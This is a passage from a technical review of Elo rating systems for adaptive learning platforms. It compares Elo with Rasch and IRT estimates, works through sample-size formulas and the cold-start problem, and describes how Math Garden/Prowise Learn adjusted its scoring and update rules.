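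The researchers also had to decide how much new answers could change these values. With K at its initial value of 1, a few answers would have overridden the old estimates. Each estimate was based on more than 100 answers, but with K set to match that number, the estimates would barely have changed. They compromised by treating each estimate as if it were based on 50 answers, which gives a K of 0.038.

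Starting Elo from earlier estimates raised AUC by an average of 0.016 over the first 30 days and by 0.002 over the last 30. Elo starting from 0 needed about 15 to 20 days to predict well, so earlier estimates are useful mainly to a platform that has to choose suitable questions from the first day of term. Most of the benefit probably comes from the difficulty estimates, which hardly changed between the years, but Kandemir and colleagues did not test difficulties and abilities separately.

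### Tests that everyone answered in full

Antal compared the methods on two 30-item exams in object-oriented programming, taken by 74 students in 2011 and 63 in 2012. Elo used a constant K of 0.4 and started every item at 0.

| Exam | Elo and Rasch difficulties | Proportion correct and Rasch difficulties | Elo and proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, 74 students | 0.942 | 0.994 | 0.937 |
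| 2012, 63 students | 0.930 | 0.991 | 0.931 |

The study design explains why proportion correct seems to beat Elo here, a pattern Wauters and colleagues had also found earlier. When everybody answers every item, proportion correct and the Rasch model must put the items in the same order, because both use only the number of correct answers. Their correlation is below 1 only because the relation between them is curved. For people of ability 0, a drop in proportion correct from 60% to 50% raises the Rasch difficulty by 0.41 logits, and a drop from 90% to 80% raises it by 0.81.

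Elo's lower correlation is about what we would expect from its constant K. With a K of 0.4, Elo estimates have an error of about 0.46 logits, while a Rasch estimate from 74 answers has a standard error of about 0.25. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit, errors of this size imply a correlation of about 0.94 between the two methods.

Antal concluded that any of the three methods could be used in a real adaptive test. The exam results do not support this conclusion for proportion correct. That method failed in Pelanek's simulation when items were selected adaptively.

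Zhang and colleagues ran their multidimensional Elo method, whose K shrinks instead of staying constant, on a published set of answers from 600 twelfth-graders to 32 science items, and compared it with a multidimensional Rasch fit. The two sets of difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.997. Elo's scale was narrower, however, with a standard deviation of 1.38 logits against 1.55, and its lowest difficulty was −3.59, against −4.45 with the Rasch fit. At those difficulties, a student of ability 0 has a 2.7% chance of getting the item wrong according to Elo and a 1.2% chance according to the Rasch fit.

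Elo and Rasch again agreed less on abilities than on difficulties. The correlation between their ability estimates was 0.90 for physics (12 items), 0.87 for chemistry (13 items) and 0.82 for biology (7 items). Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figure for biology to its few items. The Rasch fit could also estimate how strongly the three abilities were related and use the physics and chemistry answers to improve the biology estimate, while Elo passed on a fixed 21% of each update to the other subjects.

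Another cause is Elo's single pass through the answers. When the first student answers, every item is still rated 0. If that student starts by answering the easiest item correctly, their ability rating rises by 0.65 logits, but it would have risen by only 0.04 if the item had been at its final difficulty. Later students answer items whose ratings have improved, and in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues these students' ability estimates were slightly more accurate. The researchers suggest recalculating everyone's ability at the end from the final difficulties.

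### School mathematics and online chess

Morrison used answers from 494 American eighth-graders to 33 items of TIMSS, an international mathematics test, in 2011. Elo ability estimates correlated 0.956 with Rasch estimates and 0.965 with proportion correct. Rasch estimates and proportion correct correlated 0.986 with each other. Glicko estimates correlated only 0.76 to 0.79 with those of every other method.

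Morrison then predicted individual answers in two topics, algebra and number. For each topic, Morrison set aside an easy, a medium and a hard item, and estimated abilities from 5, 15 or 30 of the others. Morrison scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they match the outcomes only as well as chance would and 1 when they match perfectly. Most values were between 0.1 and 0.4, and proportion correct did best overall.

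Elo predicted answers to some items very badly. On the hard number item, which 30% of students got right, its kappa was 0.038 after 30 items, compared with 0.383 for proportion correct and 0.287 for the Rasch fit. Elo and proportion correct ranked the students almost identically, so the ranking cannot explain a tenfold difference, and the scale is a more likely cause. Morrison standardised the abilities and Elo's item ratings separately, then classed each predicted answer as "correct" or "incorrect" according to its probability. If this leaves an item's rating too high relative to the students' abilities, the method predicts that nearly everyone will fail, and kappa falls to almost zero even if the ranking is excellent.

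The chess data covered more than 20,000 games from the online site Lichess, but most players had only one or two, and Morrison evaluated the 112 who had at least 31. Elo and Rasch ratings correlated only 0.29 after 5 games, 0.59 after 15 and 0.79 after 30. Elo ratings correlated 0.998 with the proportion of wins after 5 games. When everyone starts with the same rating, Elo treats nearly every early game as an even match, so early ratings are little more than a count of wins.

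The Rasch fit predicted the next game better than Elo did after 5 games and after 30, when its kappa was about 0.35 and Elo's was about 0.26. After 15 games the two were about equal. With 112 games, a kappa has a standard error of around 0.09, so these differences are weak evidence for either method. The Bayesian and two-parameter models could not run because the table of 12,000 players against 12,000 opponents exceeded the computer's memory.

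Chess also offers a better substitute for true ability in players' official FIDE ratings, which count all their games, 12 a month on average. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* compared these ratings with estimates from Elo and from a logistic regression with one average growth curve for the whole group and a constant offset for each player. Each method used only one win or loss per active month for each of 919 young players. The researchers tuned K on 70% of the players and tested on the rest.

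With a game from every active month, Elo was about as accurate as the regression. With a game from every second month, it was somewhat worse because the players' strength had changed more between games. The error was smallest at K = 0.8 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, but the ranking of players was best at K = 0.5 and 0.6. A larger K helps ratings keep up with a group that is improving, but it adds noise to the ranking. The test is not neutral, because FIDE ratings are themselves Elo ratings, but they are based on many more games than any of the estimates being tested.

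### Agreement without a known truth

The other comparisons mostly use a batch fit as the standard, which can be misleading. In Antal's 2011 exam, each Rasch difficulty was estimated from 74 answers. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit, such estimates should correlate about 0.97 with them. Proportion correct correlated 0.994 with the Rasch estimates, which is higher than the correlation expected between those estimates and the true difficulties. Both methods used the same answers, so if an unusually strong group of students made an item look easy, both would underestimate its difficulty. A high correlation between two methods on the same data shows that they process the data similarly, but it is weak evidence that either is accurate.

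Predicting new answers is a fairer test because neither method sets the standard. But AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so multiplying every ability and difficulty by 1.5 would leave it unchanged. RMSE depends on the scale, but only weakly. If a student's true chance of answering correctly is 70%, the same multiplication raises the prediction to 78% and the expected RMSE from 0.458 to 0.465. Both methods had an RMSE of 0.419 on the mock exam, so a large difference in overall scale is unlikely. Smaller distortions could remain, for example among the hardest questions or the weakest students.

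Elo and the regression predicted the medical students' exam scores equally well, even though their ability estimates correlated only 0.86. A student who ranks near the top in cardiology under one method may rank noticeably lower under the other, and the exam scores give no reason to prefer either ranking.

Ratings can predict well even when the model behind them is wrong. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) tested results from real games against the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies Elo, and found that they often violated it. Elo still often predicted better than more complex methods that allow for those violations, because most players had too few games for the extra parameters to improve predictions. When players had many games each, the complex methods predicted better. Similarly, a Rasch-type model could predict students' answers well on sparse data even if the items differed in discrimination.

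Ordinary Elo ratings also lack standard errors. A regression or IRT fit can provide one for each estimate, which shows whether a difference of 0.3 logits between two students is likely to be real. Bolsinova and colleagues found that the variance of Elo ratings depends on the context, including how the system selects items, so a single variance figure for a whole platform would not be enough. Ordinary Elo can therefore match these models on AUC without giving teachers a measure of how far to trust an individual student's result.

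All four comparisons on student answers also used fixed tests or questions drawn mostly at random, so they didn't test how Elo compares with a batch fit when a platform chooses items by its current ratings. The simulations found inflated rating variance in that setting.

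## How many responses a stable estimate needs

Researchers use "stable" in three senses. They may mean that further answers no longer change the order of the items, or that the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is small enough for their purpose. With a constant K, they may also mean that an Elo rating has reached its stationary distribution and only fluctuates around a fixed average. A rating can be stable in one sense but not another. For example, with K at 0.4, an Elo rating reaches its stationary distribution within about 24 to 36 answers, but its typical error stays at 0.46 logits no matter how many answers follow.

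### Standard error and correlation with the truth

An answer carries w = p(1 − p) units of information, and the information in independent answers adds up. The standard error of a maximum likelihood estimate of ability or difficulty from n answers is therefore approximately

SE = 1 / √(nw)

Halving the standard error takes four times as many answers. The number needed also depends on the student's success rate. A standard error of 0.5 logits takes 16 answers if the student gets 50% right, 25 if they get 80% right, and 44 if they get 90% right.

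The expected correlation with the truth follows from this standard error and the spread of the true values. Each estimate is the true value plus an error with variance 1/(nw). If the true values have a standard deviation of σ and the errors are unrelated to them, the estimates have a variance of σ² + 1/(nw). The correlation is σ divided by the standard deviation of the estimates, which simplifies to

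r = 1 / √(1 + 1/(nwσ²))

The table uses w = 0.2, about its average value when students answer items that are not closely matched to them. The last column gives the chance that the estimates put two items in the right order when their true difficulties are half a logit apart.

| Answers | Standard error, in logits | Correlation, σ = 1 | Correlation, σ = 0.5 | Right order for two items 0.5 logits apart |
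|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 69% |
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 81% |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 94% |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 99% |

With σ = 1, a correlation of 0.90 takes 21 answers and 0.95 takes 46, but 0.99 takes about 250.

The exact difficulty order of a large item bank almost never settles. If 100 items have normally distributed difficulties with σ = 1, adjacent items near the middle of the ranking are about 0.025 logits apart. A platform would need about 16,000 answers to each of two such items to tell with 84% confidence which is harder.

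The formulas fit large data sets reasonably well. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) uses Rasch difficulties estimated from a median of 2,155 student answers per item, with a median standard error of 0.054 logits. The formula gives 0.048 if the information per answer, w, is 0.2, and 0.054 if w is 0.16, the value for an item that 80% of students get right. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulties of 14,042 multiple-choice items separately from two groups of 500 AI models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992.

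The formulas assume that ability is fixed, but a student who is learning changes, so older answers become less useful. Suppose a student's ability changes at random, typically by 0.5 logits over 200 answers, which is a variance of 0.00125 per answer. The error variance of the best possible estimate then settles at about √(0.00125/w), where w is the information per answer. At w = 0.2 this is 0.079, a standard error of 0.28 logits. If ability were fixed, 63 answers would give the same precision, but here the error stays at that level even after thousands of answers. Elo reaches this limit with a K of about 0.08.

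### Why published correlations fall below the formula

In Pelanek's simulation and on Morrison's simulated Rasch tests, Elo came within about 0.04 of these correlations. Elo falls further short in studies of real learners, mostly because of problems that more answers would not fix.

In *Acquiring Item Difficulty Estimates*, Wauters, Desmet and Van den Noortgate (2011) asked 318 Belgian students to answer 25 items on French verb conjugation. The students also rated how difficult each item was and placed it in a series of 11 items of known difficulty. Thirteen French teachers placed the items in the same series and estimated what percentage of students would answer each one correctly. The Elo ratings used a constant K of 0.4.

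The researchers compared each method's estimates with two sets of difficulties. The first, which they called the true difficulties, came from an earlier IRT calibration by Selor, the Belgian government's selection agency, on its own examinees. The second came from a Rasch fit to the 318 students' answers.

| Method | Correlation with Selor's difficulties | Correlation with the Rasch fit to the 318 students |
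|---|---|---|
| Rasch fit to the 318 students | 0.90 | – |
| Proportion correct | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Students' difficulty ratings | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Elo | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Teachers' estimated percentages | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Students placing items in a series | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Teachers placing items in a series | 0.56 | 0.44 |

With 318 answers per item, the formula gives a correlation of 0.99 between the Rasch fit and the true difficulties, but the fit correlated only 0.90 with Selor's estimates. Sampling error among the 318 students is too small to explain the gap. The verbs were probably not equally hard for Selor's examinees and for university students, and Selor's estimates had errors of their own. No method based on the students' answers could be expected to correlate much above 0.90 with Selor's estimates.

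Elo's correlation of 0.92 with the Rasch fit is about the value expected from its K. An error of 0.46 logits with σ = 1 gives a correlation of 0.91, so Elo would have done about as well with 50 students as with 318. Elo correlated 0.85 with Selor's difficulties and proportion correct correlated 0.90, but 25 items are too few to separate these values, and the researchers found no significant difference between them.

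The 2011 paper left sample size to future research. The often-repeated figure of 200 learners comes from the journal article that followed, *Item difficulty estimation* (2012), by the same three researchers. Pelanek summarises its conclusion as 200 students being enough for the data-driven methods to give reliable and highly correlated estimates. *A Multidimensional IRT Approach for Dynamically Monitoring Ability Growth* (Park, Cornillie and colleagues, 2019) cites the same figure for Elo. For a batch fit, 200 answers per item give a standard error of about 0.16 logits, which is more precision than many platforms need. The figure is of little use for Elo with the K of 0.4 that Pelanek attributes to the 2012 article, because the rating would be no more precise after 200 answers than after 40.

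### Programming tasks with 5 to 50 learners

*A warm-up for adaptive online learning environments* (Pankiewicz, 2020) varied the number of learners. The data were 50,055 submissions by 299 students to 76 tasks on RunCode, a website where first-semester computer science students in Warsaw submitted programs and could try again after feedback. Each submission counted as a match between the student and the task. Pankiewicz drew random groups of 5, 10, 20 or 50 students, 1,000 times for each size, and estimated the task difficulties from each group's submissions alone. Pankiewicz compared these estimates with those from a graded response model, an IRT model for outcomes with more than two grades, fitted to all 299 students.

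Pankiewicz repeated the analysis with limits of one to seven attempts per student on each task. The table gives the median correlations with the standard. The best-known results, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.91, are the highest at each group size and came from a limit of three or four attempts. The last column gives the correlation that the formula predicts from the average number of first attempts per task. Students tried only about 60% of the tasks, so this average was about 3 with 5 learners and 30 with 50 learners.

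| Learners | Elo, best limit | Proportion correct, best limit | Elo, first attempts only | Formula for first attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.644 | 0.378 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.784 | 0.726 | 0.433 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.852 | 0.821 | 0.484 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.533 | 0.93 |

The correlations for first attempts are low at every group size. Dividing each one by the formula's value gives between 0.58 and 0.62, so more learners reduce the sampling error but leave a gap of nearly constant size. This is probably because a task's difficulty on the first attempt correlates only about 0.6 with its difficulty over several attempts in this course. For example, most students could fail a task with one common pitfall at first, then fix their mistake in a minute. Even with thousands of learners, the correlation for first-attempt estimates would probably not rise much above 0.6.

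The higher figures do not mean that five answers per item are enough, because students could attempt each task up to four times. They averaged 2.3 submissions to each task they tried, so 5 learners produced about 7 submissions per task and 50 produced about 67. The formula gives correlations of 0.76 and 0.96 for that many independent answers. Elo reached only 0.70 and 0.90, probably in part because repeated attempts by one student are not independent. The small groups also belonged to the 299 students used to set the standard, so the agreement looks slightly better than it would with new students.

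Elo beat proportion correct by 0.06 with 5 learners but by only 0.01 with 50. Pankiewicz attributes this to how quickly Elo adjusts. Elo's starting value probably also contributes, since it works like a prior and helps most when there are few answers. For example, after a single successful submission, proportion correct is 100%, while Elo rates the task only slightly easier than average.

### Rules of thumb

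Pelanek advises that a system needs at least 100 students to estimate item difficulties well, but each item may get fewer than 100 answers. In his simulation, students answered an average of 55 of the 150 items, so with 100 students each item would have received about 37 answers, and the standard error of its difficulty would have been about 0.37 logits. If all 100 students answer an item, the standard error is 0.22 logits.

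The usual figures are 10 and about 30 answers per person. Ten answers are enough to rank students roughly, but the standard error of 0.71 logits is too large for judging one student's progress. Thirty answers reduce it to about 0.4. Similarly, FIDE keeps K at 40 points until a new chess player has completed 30 games. Against evenly matched opponents, those 30 games close about 83% of the initial gap between a player's rating and true strength.

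Rasch analysts base their sample-size advice on the standard error of an item's difficulty estimate. Wright (1977), in *Misunderstanding the Rasch Model*, gave this error as √(C/N) for N people, where C lies between 4 and 9 if the success rate is between 1/8 and 7/8. Taking 6 as a typical value of C gives N = 6/SE², so a standard error of 0.25 logits requires about 100 people, 0.15 about 250 and 0.10 600. Wright concluded that 500 people are more than adequate for calibration and that as few as 100 give useful results.

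He also reports that with at least 30 items reasonably centred on the person, random errors in item difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits shift the person's ability estimate by no more than 0.1 logits. The errors largely cancel out. By his formula, 24 people per item would be enough for this kind of measurement. Errors matter more in adaptive practice, because the platform chooses each question using a single item's difficulty. If an item is 0.5 logits harder than its rating, a student expected to have a 75% chance of success has only a 65% chance.

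In *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, Linacre (1994) turned these formulas into a table that Rasch analysts still use. The first three columns below come from that table. The next column gives the largest constant K at which Elo has the same precision when w = 0.2, and the last gives the number of answers in three settling times at that K.

| Precision of the difficulty | People needed, from good to poor targeting | Linacre's advice | Largest constant K for Elo | Answers before Elo settles |
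|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 logit, 95% confidence | 16–36 | 30 | 0.48 | 32 |
| Within 1 logit, 99% confidence | 27–61 | 50 | 0.29 | 52 |
| Within 0.5 logits, 95% confidence | 64–144 | 100 | 0.12 | 122 |
| Within 0.5 logits, 99% confidence | 108–243 | 150 | 0.07 | 204 |

Elo needs about as many answers as Linacre recommends for the rougher levels of precision and up to a third more for the finer ones, provided that K suits the desired precision. With K at 0.4, Elo reaches the first level but none of the others. With an uncertainty function, it can reach any of them, but it needs extra answers if the constants are poorly chosen.

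The same numbers apply to people, because the Rasch model treats people and items symmetrically. Linacre concludes that 30 people answering 30 items should give estimates of both that are stable within 1 logit. He adds that an item needs at least 8 correct and 8 incorrect answers, so an item that 95% of students get right needs about 160 students. For high-stakes tests, he recommends 250 people or more.

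Wright and Tennant (1996), in *Sample Size Again*, recommend starting with a pilot study of 30 people instead of waiting for the full sample, because 50 good test sessions are more useful than 200 badly run ones. Medical studies also still use the rule of 100. *Rasch Analysis of the Arabic Fear-Avoidance Beliefs Questionnaire*, a study of people with low back pain, cites the rule for its minimum sample of 100.

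Models with more parameters need more answers. According to *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (2026), the usual advice is 500 people for the two-parameter model and 1,000 for the three-parameter model, which also estimates each item's guessing rate. In its simulations, which linked different tests through shared items, samples below 100 were too small to recover the parameters adequately. Elo, like the Rasch model, needs fewer answers because it leaves out discrimination, but if items do differ in discrimination, more answers will not remove the resulting errors.

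All these rules assume that the people and items are reasonably matched and that the model fits. Schroeders and Gnambs (2025), in *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory*, recommend simulating the planned study instead. A platform can do the same for Elo by choosing abilities and difficulties for its expected numbers of students and items, generating answers from them, running its own update and selection rules on those answers, and checking how far the ratings are from the chosen values.

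### The cold start

These figures are the numbers of answers an estimate needs, but a new platform has to choose items before it has collected any. Researchers call this the cold start. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* (2025) distinguishes a cold user, who has not answered anything, from a cold item, which nobody has answered. The terms come from research on recommender systems.

If a student and an item are both new, Elo rates them 0 and predicts a 50% chance of a correct answer. A correct answer raises the student's rating by K/2 and lowers the item's by K/2, whether the student is strong or the item is easy. Only other students' answers to the same item and the same student's answers to other items can distinguish the two explanations.

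Answers from new students give only a little less information about item difficulty than answers from students of known ability, as long as the platform selects items at random. If abilities are normally distributed with σ = 1 and the item is of average difficulty, an answer carries about 0.21 units of information on average when the student's ability is known and 0.17 when nothing is known about the student. A platform would need about 20% more answers per item to make up the difference.

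Choosing items adaptively too soon causes larger problems. A platform that aims for a 75% success rate gives a new student items rated 1.1 logits below the starting value of 0. If the student's true ability is −1.5, they get only 40% of those items right, which may be discouraging. Early adaptive selection also leaves some items with few answers and distorts their ratings, so Zhang and colleagues recommend a random phase first. When the total number of answers is fixed, they also recommend giving longer tests to fewer people, because better ability estimates improve every later update. Kandemir and colleagues avoided much of the cold start by using the previous year's estimates as starting values, but a new platform has no earlier estimates to use.

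Information about learners can replace some of the missing answers. Another method by Park and colleagues, based on explanatory IRT, predicts a new learner's initial ability from characteristics such as age, gender or a learning disability. It also estimates how ability changes while a learner is away from the platform. It then uses the learner's answers to correct the prediction.

### What a predicted difficulty is worth

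A prediction can do the same for a new item. Its value in answers follows from the correlation formula. If predictions correlate ρ with the true difficulties, they leave an unexplained variance of σ²(1 − ρ²). A prediction is then as good as

n = ρ² / ((1 − ρ²) × w × σ²)

answers to the item, on top of knowing how difficulties are distributed in general.

| Correlation of the prediction with true difficulty | Answers it is worth, w = 0.2 and σ = 1 |
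|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 21 |

In the study by Wauters and colleagues, the teachers' estimated percentages had a correlation of 0.80, which would make them about as informative as nine student answers per item. They would help when an item is new but add little once a hundred students have answered it. The teachers' placement of items in a series had a correlation of 0.56, which would make it only as informative as two or three answers per item.

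Language models now make such predictions without any student data. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) tested ten models with eight families of prompts on questions from ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers. The predictions were useful for ranking the questions by difficulty but systematically off in level and spread. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used models to simulate students of different abilities and derived the difficulties from the simulated answers. The correlations were encouraging for the larger models, but the researchers do not yet consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes use.

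If every item on a new platform starts with a difficulty one logit too low, the zero of the scale shifts. Once the students' ratings have shifted with it, the predicted chances of a correct answer are the same as they would have been without the error. If only the new items in an existing bank start one logit too low, the platform will give them to students who are too weak for them. A platform can correct this by comparing the predicted difficulties of older items with their estimated difficulties, then adjusting the level and spread of its predictions to fit.

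Bayesian estimation combines predictions with answers by using the predictions as prior distributions. Ulitzsch, Belov and colleagues (2026), in *Using item parameter predictions for reducing calibration sample requirements*, predicted the parameters of a three-parameter model from the linguistic features of items on a high-stakes admission test. With current prediction accuracy, these priors reduced the required sample by a negligible amount compared with priors based only on the distribution of earlier items' parameters. This is probably because a prediction is worth only two to five answers (see the table above), while a calibration needs hundreds. In simulations with more accurate predictions, the sample could shrink if the predictions were either very good for difficulty or good for discrimination and guessing.

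Elo can use a prediction too, by starting the item's rating at the predicted value and setting the first K to the unexplained variance. For σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the first K is 0.36 instead of 1, and the uncertainty function becomes 0.36/(1 + 0.072n) at w = 0.2. If K starts at 1, the first few answers largely overwrite the prediction. If it starts far below 0.36, correcting a bad prediction takes many more answers.

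## Learning platforms that have run on Elo for years

Most simulations keep every ability fixed, but children on a working platform learn, take long breaks, share accounts and sometimes get help. Math Garden, a Dutch website where primary school children practise arithmetic, opened in 2008 with Elo ratings for both the children and the problems. *Learning As It Happens* (Brinkhuis, Savi and colleagues, 2018) reported that it had recorded over a billion answers. It is now part of Prowise Learn, which also offers Dutch and English. At the start of 2024, Prowise Learn had 65 games, about 160,000 items, 40,000 players a week and a million answers a day, according to *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (Vermeiren, Kruis and colleagues, 2025).

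### Scoring speed as well as accuracy

*Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model* (Klinkenberg, Straatemeier and van der Maas, 2011) reports the system's first results. In ten months, 3,648 children solved over 3.5 million problems, about a third of them outside school hours. *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach* (Hofman, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) explains why the team did not use an ordinary adaptive test. Such a test needs items of known difficulty, and pretesting more than 50,000 items was not feasible. It also works best when people fail half the items, which the researchers considered unethical for children's practice. Elo removed the need for pretesting, and the team aimed for a 75% success rate instead.

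Easy items give less information about a child's ability, so Math Garden also scores speed. Each item shows a row of coins, and one coin disappears every second. A child who answers correctly wins the remaining coins, and under the original rule a child who answered wrongly lost the same number. The Elo update then compares this score with the expected score instead of comparing 1 or 0 with p. The table shows the scores under the original rule for an item with a 20-second limit, along with the rule that replaced it in 2019.

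| Answer | Original rule, coins | Rule since 2019, coins |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after 8 seconds | +12 | +12 |
| Correct after 18 seconds | +2 | +2 |
| Wrong after 5 seconds | −15 | −2 |
| Wrong after 8 seconds | −12 | −2 |
| Wrong after 19 seconds | −1 | −2 |

In 2012, Gunter Maris and Han van der Maas derived a model from the original rule that keeps the Rasch formula for the chance of a correct answer and adds a prediction for response times. If children behaved exactly as this model assumes, an answer at a 75% success rate would carry 0.27 units of information. Accuracy alone gives 0.19 at that rate and 0.25 for an item perfectly matched to the child's ability. Using response times would therefore more than make up for the information lost by giving easier items.

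Children can choose a success rate of 60%, 75% or 90%. The platform draws a target close to the chosen rate, finds the ten items nearest to it and presents the one that children have played least.

### Evidence that the ratings measure something

The 2011 article reported high reliability and validity, and later work supports those findings. Hofman and colleagues (2020) cite a study in which ability ratings from the arithmetic games correlated highly with paper-and-pencil tests. In *Math Garden*, Straatemeier (2014) found that a few problem characteristics explained a large part of the differences in difficulty among addition, subtraction and multiplication items, and that the difficulties were stable over time. *A psychometric perspective on personalized assessment in education* (2023) found the scoring rule reliable and valid in several domains.

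Growth in ratings over time also looks plausible. Hofman and colleagues ran Urnings, the urn-based rating system, on stored answers and followed children born in 2007. The children's average subtraction rating rose as they grew older, with clear differences between school grades. Their ratings in Mastermind, a logic game that schools do not teach, also rose but showed no large differences between grades. This contrast would not appear if ratings reflected only time spent on the website.

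This evidence supports the ordering of children and items more strongly than the distances between them. Most of it comes from the group that built the platform, and one of the 2025 paper's researchers works for Prowise one day a week.

### Item ratings that fell by nine points

In one of the games, the average item rating fell from 5 to −4 in two years. Vermeiren and colleagues attribute this to learning. An item loses as many rating points as the child gains, so as children improve, item ratings fall and the items seem to get easier.

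Suppose 1,000 children each improve by one logit while practising 100 items. The gap between the average ratings of children and items has to widen by one logit, but if K is the same for both, the sum of all the ratings cannot change. The children's ratings therefore rise by only 0.09 on average and the items' ratings fall by 0.91, so nearly all of the learning is recorded as the items getting easier.

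This item drift moves the whole scale, whereas rating variance inflation spreads the ratings apart. Drift would happen even if the platform chose items at random. It barely affects which item an active child gets next, because the child's rating moves along with the items, but it does affect children who return after a long break. A child who left with a rating of 5, when the average item was also at 5, would come back to a bank with an average of −4. The platform would then look for items rated about 4, which are now among the hardest.

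The team's solution was to update items in pairs:

1. When a child scores above expectation on one item and below expectation on the next in the same session, or the reverse, the platform updates both items.
2. It calculates the usual Elo change for each item and averages the two sizes.
3. It lowers the rating of the item on which the child did better than expected by that average, and raises the other by the same amount.

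Suppose K is 0.01 and a child scores 0.3 above expectation on item A, then 0.5 below expectation on item B. Separate updates would lower A's difficulty rating by 0.003 and raise B's by 0.005. The paired update lowers A's and raises B's by 0.004 each, so the average difficulty of all items stays the same. The child's rating still changes after every answer. Paired updating resembles conditional maximum likelihood, which also estimates item difficulty from pairs in which the same person got one item right and the other wrong.

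The item ratings stabilized from 2011. Vermeiren and colleagues plotted one child's rating, which had fallen along with the items' ratings and then began to rise again. However, only about 35% of answers now change an item's rating. That is enough for a platform with a million answers a day, but a small one would calibrate its items almost three times more slowly. Vermeiren and colleagues suggest that a smaller platform could keep a queue of unpaired answers and match each new one with any answer in the queue.

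Fixing the average difficulty works only as long as the set of items stays the same. If the platform adds 500 hard problems, the average should rise. Hofman and colleagues propose fixing the average difficulty of a core set of items instead, so that other items can be added or removed.

### A smaller penalty for mistakes

The rule changed in 2019 because schools complained that children disliked losing so many coins for a quick mistake. Children now lose 10% of the maximum reward for a wrong answer, however long they took.

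The obvious worry about the new rule was that children would start guessing quickly. Vermeiren and colleagues compared a million answers to the addition game under each rule and found no difference in the distribution of response times. The new rule also fitted the data better. The model behind the old rule predicts that children who find an item easy take longer over their wrong answers, but they actually answered faster, perhaps because their mistakes were slips. The new model predicts that the time taken over a wrong answer doesn't depend on ability, which is closer to the data but still not quite right.

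The change also has a drawback for measurement, because the chance of a correct answer no longer follows the Rasch formula exactly. To give a child a 75% chance, the platform now has to choose an item about 1.64 points below the child's rating instead of 1.10. Anyone who compares Prowise Learn ratings with Rasch estimates from the same answers has to allow for this difference in scale.

### A K-factor that reacts to surprises

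Math Garden originally set K from an uncertainty value U, which started at 1, fell by 1/40 with each answer and rose by 1/30 for each day without practice. A new child answering a well-calibrated item had five times the default K, and after 40 answers K was back at the default, even if the child's rating was still far from their true ability. With Math Garden's default K of 0.0075 and scores between −1 and 1, the first 40 answers would close only about a fifth of the initial gap between rating and ability.

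The new version replaces U with a trend, T, which records whether recent scores have been mostly above or below expectation:

T ← (1 − α) × T + α × (+1 if the score was above expectation, −1 if below)

α sets how quickly T reacts. If α is 0.1, five good surprises in a row take T from 0 to 0.41, and ten take it to 0.65. K is the size of T, scaled down, with a minimum of 0.2 for children and 0.001 for items. K is also slightly higher for children during their first 20 answers.

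With K set to 0.2, a rating closes 63% of the gap to a learner's true ability in about 30 answers, if children behave as the new scoring model assumes. At the old default K, this would take about 500 answers. Vermeiren and colleagues illustrate the new K with the records of two learners, one whose ability was stable and one who was improving, but they do not report how much it improved accuracy. They chose the settings with an A/B test, which gave different versions to different users.

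The 2025 paper recommends all three changes to other Elo platforms, but this one can cause problems where answers are scored only as right or wrong, because the trend T counts whether each score is above or below expectation, not by how much. If such a platform aims for 75% success, a correctly rated child is above expectation three times out of four, so T would settle around 0.5 and K would stay high even though the rating is right. In Prowise Learn, a slow correct answer also counts as below expectation, so the same child beats the expected score only about 55% of the time and T stays near 0.1. A platform without speed scores could average r − p instead of its sign, since r − p is zero on average when the rating is right.

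### Why the spread grew so little

Hofman and colleagues plotted the weekly standard deviation of the item ratings in the subtraction game from January 2013 to September 2017, and it rose throughout. Bolsinova and colleagues put the increase at about 3% in four years, though they describe it as growth in the spread of ability. The game already used paired updates, which keep the average item rating constant but can't stop the ratings of hard items from rising while those of easy items fall.

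A 3% increase would move a rating from 3 logits above average to 3.09. As Bolsinova and colleagues suggest, Math Garden's small K for items probably explains why the simulated systems inflated much faster than Math Garden did. An item's rating has a typical error of 0.39 logits at the simulations' K of 0.3, but only 0.06 at Math Garden's old default and 0.02 at a K of 0.001. With errors that small, items rated 2 would have an average true difficulty above 1.99, instead of the 1.87 in the earlier example.

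The easier items probably also slow inflation, since inflation in the simulations was fastest at 50% success. The rule that picks the least-played of ten suitable items probably helps too, because it makes an item's chance of selection depend less on the current error in its rating. Some of the growth may be real, since children's abilities could have spread apart and some items could have become easier or harder as teaching changed.

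### Outline Maps

Pelanek describes a second long-running platform, Outline Maps, where people practise the locations of countries, cities and rivers. By 2016 it had collected over 15 million answers from more than 100,000 students, and its Elo difficulty estimates were close to those from JML.

Outline Maps uses Elo mainly to estimate what students knew before practising. This makes it easier for its estimates to agree with those from JML, which assumes that ability does not change. An item with many answers also has a tiny K, so unusually strong or weak new students change its difficulty estimate only slightly. Math Garden, in contrast, tracks children who practise the same skills for years, and the zero-sum update caused problems there. Outline Maps is therefore good evidence for using Elo to calibrate items, but weaker evidence for using it to measure growth.

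### Reading a child's growth curve

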